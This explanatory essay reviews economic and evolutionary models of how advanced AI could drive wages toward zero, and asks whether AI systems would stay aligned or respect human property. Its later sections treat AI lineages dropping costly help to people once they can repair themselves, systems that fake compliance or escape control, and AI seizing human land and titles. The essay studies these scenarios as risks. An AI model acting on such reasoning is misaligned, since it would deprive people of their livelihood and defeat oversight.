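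Restrepo shows why AI would take over work that the economy needs in order to grow, which he calls bottleneck work. If only people produced energy, for example, the energy supply would stay nearly fixed while everything else expanded, and energy would become so valuable that it would be worth using computing power to produce it. People can keep only what Restrepo calls supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or live performance, without which the economy can still grow. Even there, pay stays below the cost of automating the job, because otherwise someone would automate it.

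Labor's share of income then shrinks toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that all human brains together perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations a second, and today's computers about 10²¹. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain performs, labor could earn at most half of all income once computers matched the combined computing capacity of human brains, and at most 1 percent once they had a hundred times that capacity.

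Total wages would still be no lower than before AI. Restrepo proves this by imagining an institutional refuge, a zone without AI. A small, representative group of workers moves there, produces everything as people did before AI, and earns the old wages. In an efficient economy, this move can't raise total output, so the workers must have been producing at least as much outside the zone, and in Restrepo's model they earn what they produce.

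The proof assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because its members would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Thompson and colleagues add rare earth minerals to the list. They also doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers, since wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

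### When AI bids for land

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, worked out what a fixed supply of land does to wages. He writes total output as

Y = A LᵃKᵇWᶜ

where L is labor, including AI labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to one. The wage is what one more unit of labor adds to output.

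Suppose the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and labor and capital both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same. The wage then falls by half, since 1,000 to the power −0.1 is 0.5, and rent on land rises about 500-fold. A day's wage rents a thousandth as much land as before, and someone who depends on that wage may be unable to afford food, because growing it takes land. Better technology would raise wages, but it would raise rents by the same factor. Workers could still afford food if growing it took much less land.

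In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because when workers starved, labor became scarcer and pay recovered. If AI can do the same jobs, wages could fall to the cost of running an AI system, which could be lower than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett thinks that rapid innovation could keep wages high for many years, but not forever, because of physical limits. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Gains from trade do not rule this out, and they did not save the horses that cars replaced. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* gives the example of a farmer, who produces little without land, a tractor and seeds, all of which AI might use better.

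In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, which food production uses heavily. In one of his simulations, automation at first makes the remaining human work more valuable, and wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then collapse. The turning point depends on the parameter values he chose, but the pattern resembles an extinction debt, because workers could look secure for years after the automation that will ruin them has begun.

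Some economists describe conditions under which human work would keep its value:

- Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, draws attention to an assumption in a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. People keep their share of income, at least for a time, if useful tasks can become ever more complex, and lose it if complexity has an upper limit.
- *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's equations. People can keep essential work if total computing power stops growing, or if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost.
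- *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion. It locates the real bottleneck in checking what AI has done, so people would still be needed to set goals, verify results and accept liability.

Liability law can create a reason to hire people. If a court will hold only a person responsible for a failed bridge, a person has to approve the design. That reason would disappear if courts came to let an AI system with enough assets to pay damages take legal responsibility instead.

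Falling wages need not mean poverty, as Barnett emphasizes, because people can also live on dividends, welfare or charity. Landowners in the example above receive a tenth of total output, which grows about 500-fold, so their rents alone come to about 50 times the old economy's total output. Restrepo similarly argues that combined income from wages and land would rise even if land were scarce. People who own no land would share in the rents only through redistribution, and the owners would benefit only while others respected their titles.

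### Helping people in exchange for repairs

AI systems might have a reason to respect human interests if they could not persist without people. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, tested this idea with a model from evolutionary theory. In the model, behavior that leads to more copies of an AI system becomes more common, even if the system does not reason about people or care about them.

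The model describes lineages, groups of AI copies that share software and infrastructure. Each cycle of training and deployment lasts between a few months and a year. In a normal cycle, a "self-directed" copy spends all its resources on growth and leads to m copies in the next cycle. An "aligned" copy spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people and leads to m(1 − c) copies.

In each cycle, there is a small probability p that something all the copies share fails, and then a copy has successors only if someone restores it. Similarly, in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

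If people prefer to restore copies that have helped them, helping works as insurance. Suppose that self-directed copies double in each normal cycle, that helping people reduces an aligned copy's output by 10 percent, and that a shared failure destroys every copy in 5 percent of cycles, after which people restore all the aligned copies and no others. A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. A wholly aligned lineage grows by about 75 percent per cycle in the long run, and a lineage in which half the copies are aligned grows by about 78 percent. The half-aligned lineage loses half its copies in each failure, but it grows faster than the wholly aligned one in normal cycles, which are far more common. Over many cycles, it outnumbers lineages with any other mix.

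When people offer only repairs, the most successful share of aligned copies is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

where s is the accuracy with which people target their help, and must be above one half. They restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The lineage's capacity to repair itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to repair it, is h. If the formula gives a number below zero, no alignment survives, and if it gives a number above one, every copy is aligned.

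The table shows f for a shared failure in 2 percent of cycles and an alignment cost of 10 percent.

| Targeting accuracy (s) | No self-repair | Self-repair at 5% of human capacity | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these values, alignment disappears if people target their help with less than about 86 percent accuracy, even when AI cannot repair itself. It also disappears once AI's capacity for self-repair exceeds about 20 percent of people's, even if people target their help perfectly.

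### How the incentive wears away

Growth in the number of AI copies can remove AI's incentive to stay aligned without any change in technology. Suppose people have a fixed total capacity for repairs, they repair only aligned copies, and AI's self-repair starts at 5 percent of what people provide per copy. When the AI population doubles, each copy receives half as much human help, so self-repair rises to 10 percent of that help. The aligned share falls from 15 to 10 percent, and a second doubling nearly eliminates it. Lo and Zhao show that this loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without people. If it cannot, failures repeatedly reduce its numbers, and alignment can return.

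A lineage can also spend resources on its own repair systems. If helping people takes 10 percent of its resources and accuracy is 95 percent, each unit spent on helping them returns nine times what people provide in restoring one copy. If a unit spent on repair robots returns more than that, the most successful lineages abandon alignment completely and at once.

People may also stop targeting their help, because checking which AI systems have been helpful takes effort, while the benefits of helpful AI can reach everyone. With the table's values and no self-repair, more than 71 percent of people would have to target perfectly if the rest helped at random. Lo and Zhao show that when everyone shares the benefits equally, natural selection eliminates the people who make the effort. Human generations are too long for this to matter soon, but free riding does not require evolution, since a government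 or company can stop checking in a single budget.

Aligning only some copies of the AI may also be too little to keep people alive. In the model, aligned copies raise human population growth, self-directed copies lower it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common relative to people. If the effects can grow without limit and one self-directed copy does as much harm as one aligned copy does good, at least half the copies must be aligned. The table's best case, 20 percent, is enough only if an aligned copy does more than four times as much good as a self-directed one does harm.

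Lo and Zhao also simulated a race in which more people favor alignment by providing more repairs, while more AI copies make any shortage of alignment more harmful. In one set of 1,000 simulations, people needed an aligned share of 32 percent, and the share passed that level within ten human generations in 52 percent of runs. Frequent breakdowns slowed the growth of AI and gave people time. AI suffered five shared failures in the first human generation of one simulation that people won, compared with one in a simulation that they lost.

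In the model, AI that cannot repair itself at all never drives the human population to zero, even if too few copies are aligned. As the population shrinks, people can restore less AI after each failure, so AI numbers fall further. AI then does less harm, and people can recover.

### Testing the assumptions

Nobody has measured the quantities in the model, and Lo and Zhao present the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They drew 400,000 combinations of values from illustrative ranges, assuming no self-repair, and only 2.4 percent produced enough alignment for human survival. When they changed four of the ranges in people's favor, the figure rose to 99.7 percent, so the result depends mostly on guessed ranges. A more informative result is that with self-repair at a tenth of human capacity, alignment disappeared entirely in 95 percent of the original combinations.

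In the model, copies in a lineage also choose independently whether to help, so the lineage can hedge. But copies of the same software often behave alike. If all the copies in a lineage do the same thing in each cycle, the best strategy is either full alignment or none. With the table's failure rate and cost, full alignment then survives only if self-repair stays below about 0.6 percent of human capacity, compared with 20 percent when copies choose independently.

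Selection also takes time. In simulations where people lose control over which AI systems spread, alignment took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to its new level. Selection alone would give people centuries, but developers can change a model's behavior in one training run, and AI systems that design their successors could too.

In the model, people can increase alignment most by rewarding favored copies during normal times. When people also gave these copies extra resources worth 20 percent of a normal yield, the share of combinations with enough alignment rose from 2.4 to 36 percent. Full alignment wins if the rewards cover the cost of helping. At a cost of 10 percent and an accuracy of 95 percent, a reward of about 11 percent is enough. Today's market works somewhat like this, because customers pay for useful AI and the revenue funds more computing power. But to keep providing such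 rewards, people would need a large share of the world's income. In Restrepo's economy, they could not earn that share by working, so they would have to own the computers, the land or the companies.

Lo and Zhao find that punishing unhelpful AI works only within limits, since harsh penalties combined with imperfect checks can favor systems that merely appear to comply or that escape control. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Humans and AI coexisted stably under moderate governance, but too little or too much could let one side dominate or leave both with weak benefits. Both models optimistically assume that the governing humans share one set of interests.

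### Who would enforce human property

A refuge based on property needs courts, police and a government that can pay for them. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI may gradually erode the two main sources of modern tax revenue, labor income and human consumption. Governments would then have to tax AI itself, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to harvesting a growing stock, such as fish. The more a government takes now, the less remains to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how strongly people prefer income today to income later.

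A government that relied on such taxes would depend on the industry it was supposed to restrain, much as some states depend on oil companies. Thompson and colleagues see a related danger that could arise before AI has any independent power. The stronger party would then be a small group of people, the owners of AI companies, who could become so rich that they dominate politics. Workers might no longer receive even the value of what they produce.

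AI systems might respect human property at first, but their interests could change if they came to control its enforcement. Pessimists compare people's prospects with those of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have their own social rules and know whom to trust, but people never joined that system and have taken most of their habitat. Chimpanzees now keep only niche habitats, some of which survive because a few people donate money. On this view, AI systems would develop ways of trading and owning things that people could not follow, and would disregard human property titles much as logging companies disregard chimpanzee territory.

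The comparison leaves out that people already have property law and that AI systems are learning to work within it. A person could employ an AI agent with a legal duty to act in the client's interest, whereas no chimpanzee could hire a human lawyer. The agent could manage land and investments in markets that the client did not understand. The client would still need a way to tell whether the agent was loyal, and a court that could punish it if it was not.

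The strongest reason to expect AI systems to respect human property is that they may need property rules among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should rely on shared law more than on giving machines human values. AI systems that trade with one another have to trust that contracts will hold and that a stronger partner will not seize what it wants. If they took everything from people because people were weak, each would have reason to fear being next, and they could lose more than they gained.

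This works only if AI systems see the seizure of human property as a precedent for seizing their own. Human history suggests that stronger groups can often take a weaker group's property while keeping their own secure. Courts protected European settlers in North America from seizing one another's property, while the same legal system let Congress take the Black Hills from the Sioux. AI systems could easily distinguish themselves from humans in the same way, and none would have to worry about being treated as human.

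Mixing human and AI property would make it harder to strip humans of property rights while keeping those of AI systems. If people held shares in the same companies as AI systems, and AI systems had bought their land from humans, cancelling human titles would throw many AI titles into doubt. A separate territory for humans would lack this protection, since AI systems could take it without disturbing any of their own contracts.

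The more people owned, the more AI systems would gain by seizing it. If people held 1 percent of an economy that doubled every year, seizing their share would give AI systems about as much as five days of growth. If people held a tenth, as the landowners do in the example based on Barnett's equation, the gain would be about eight weeks of growth. Owning the land would support people most securely while the law held, but it would also give AI systems the most to gain by breaking the law.
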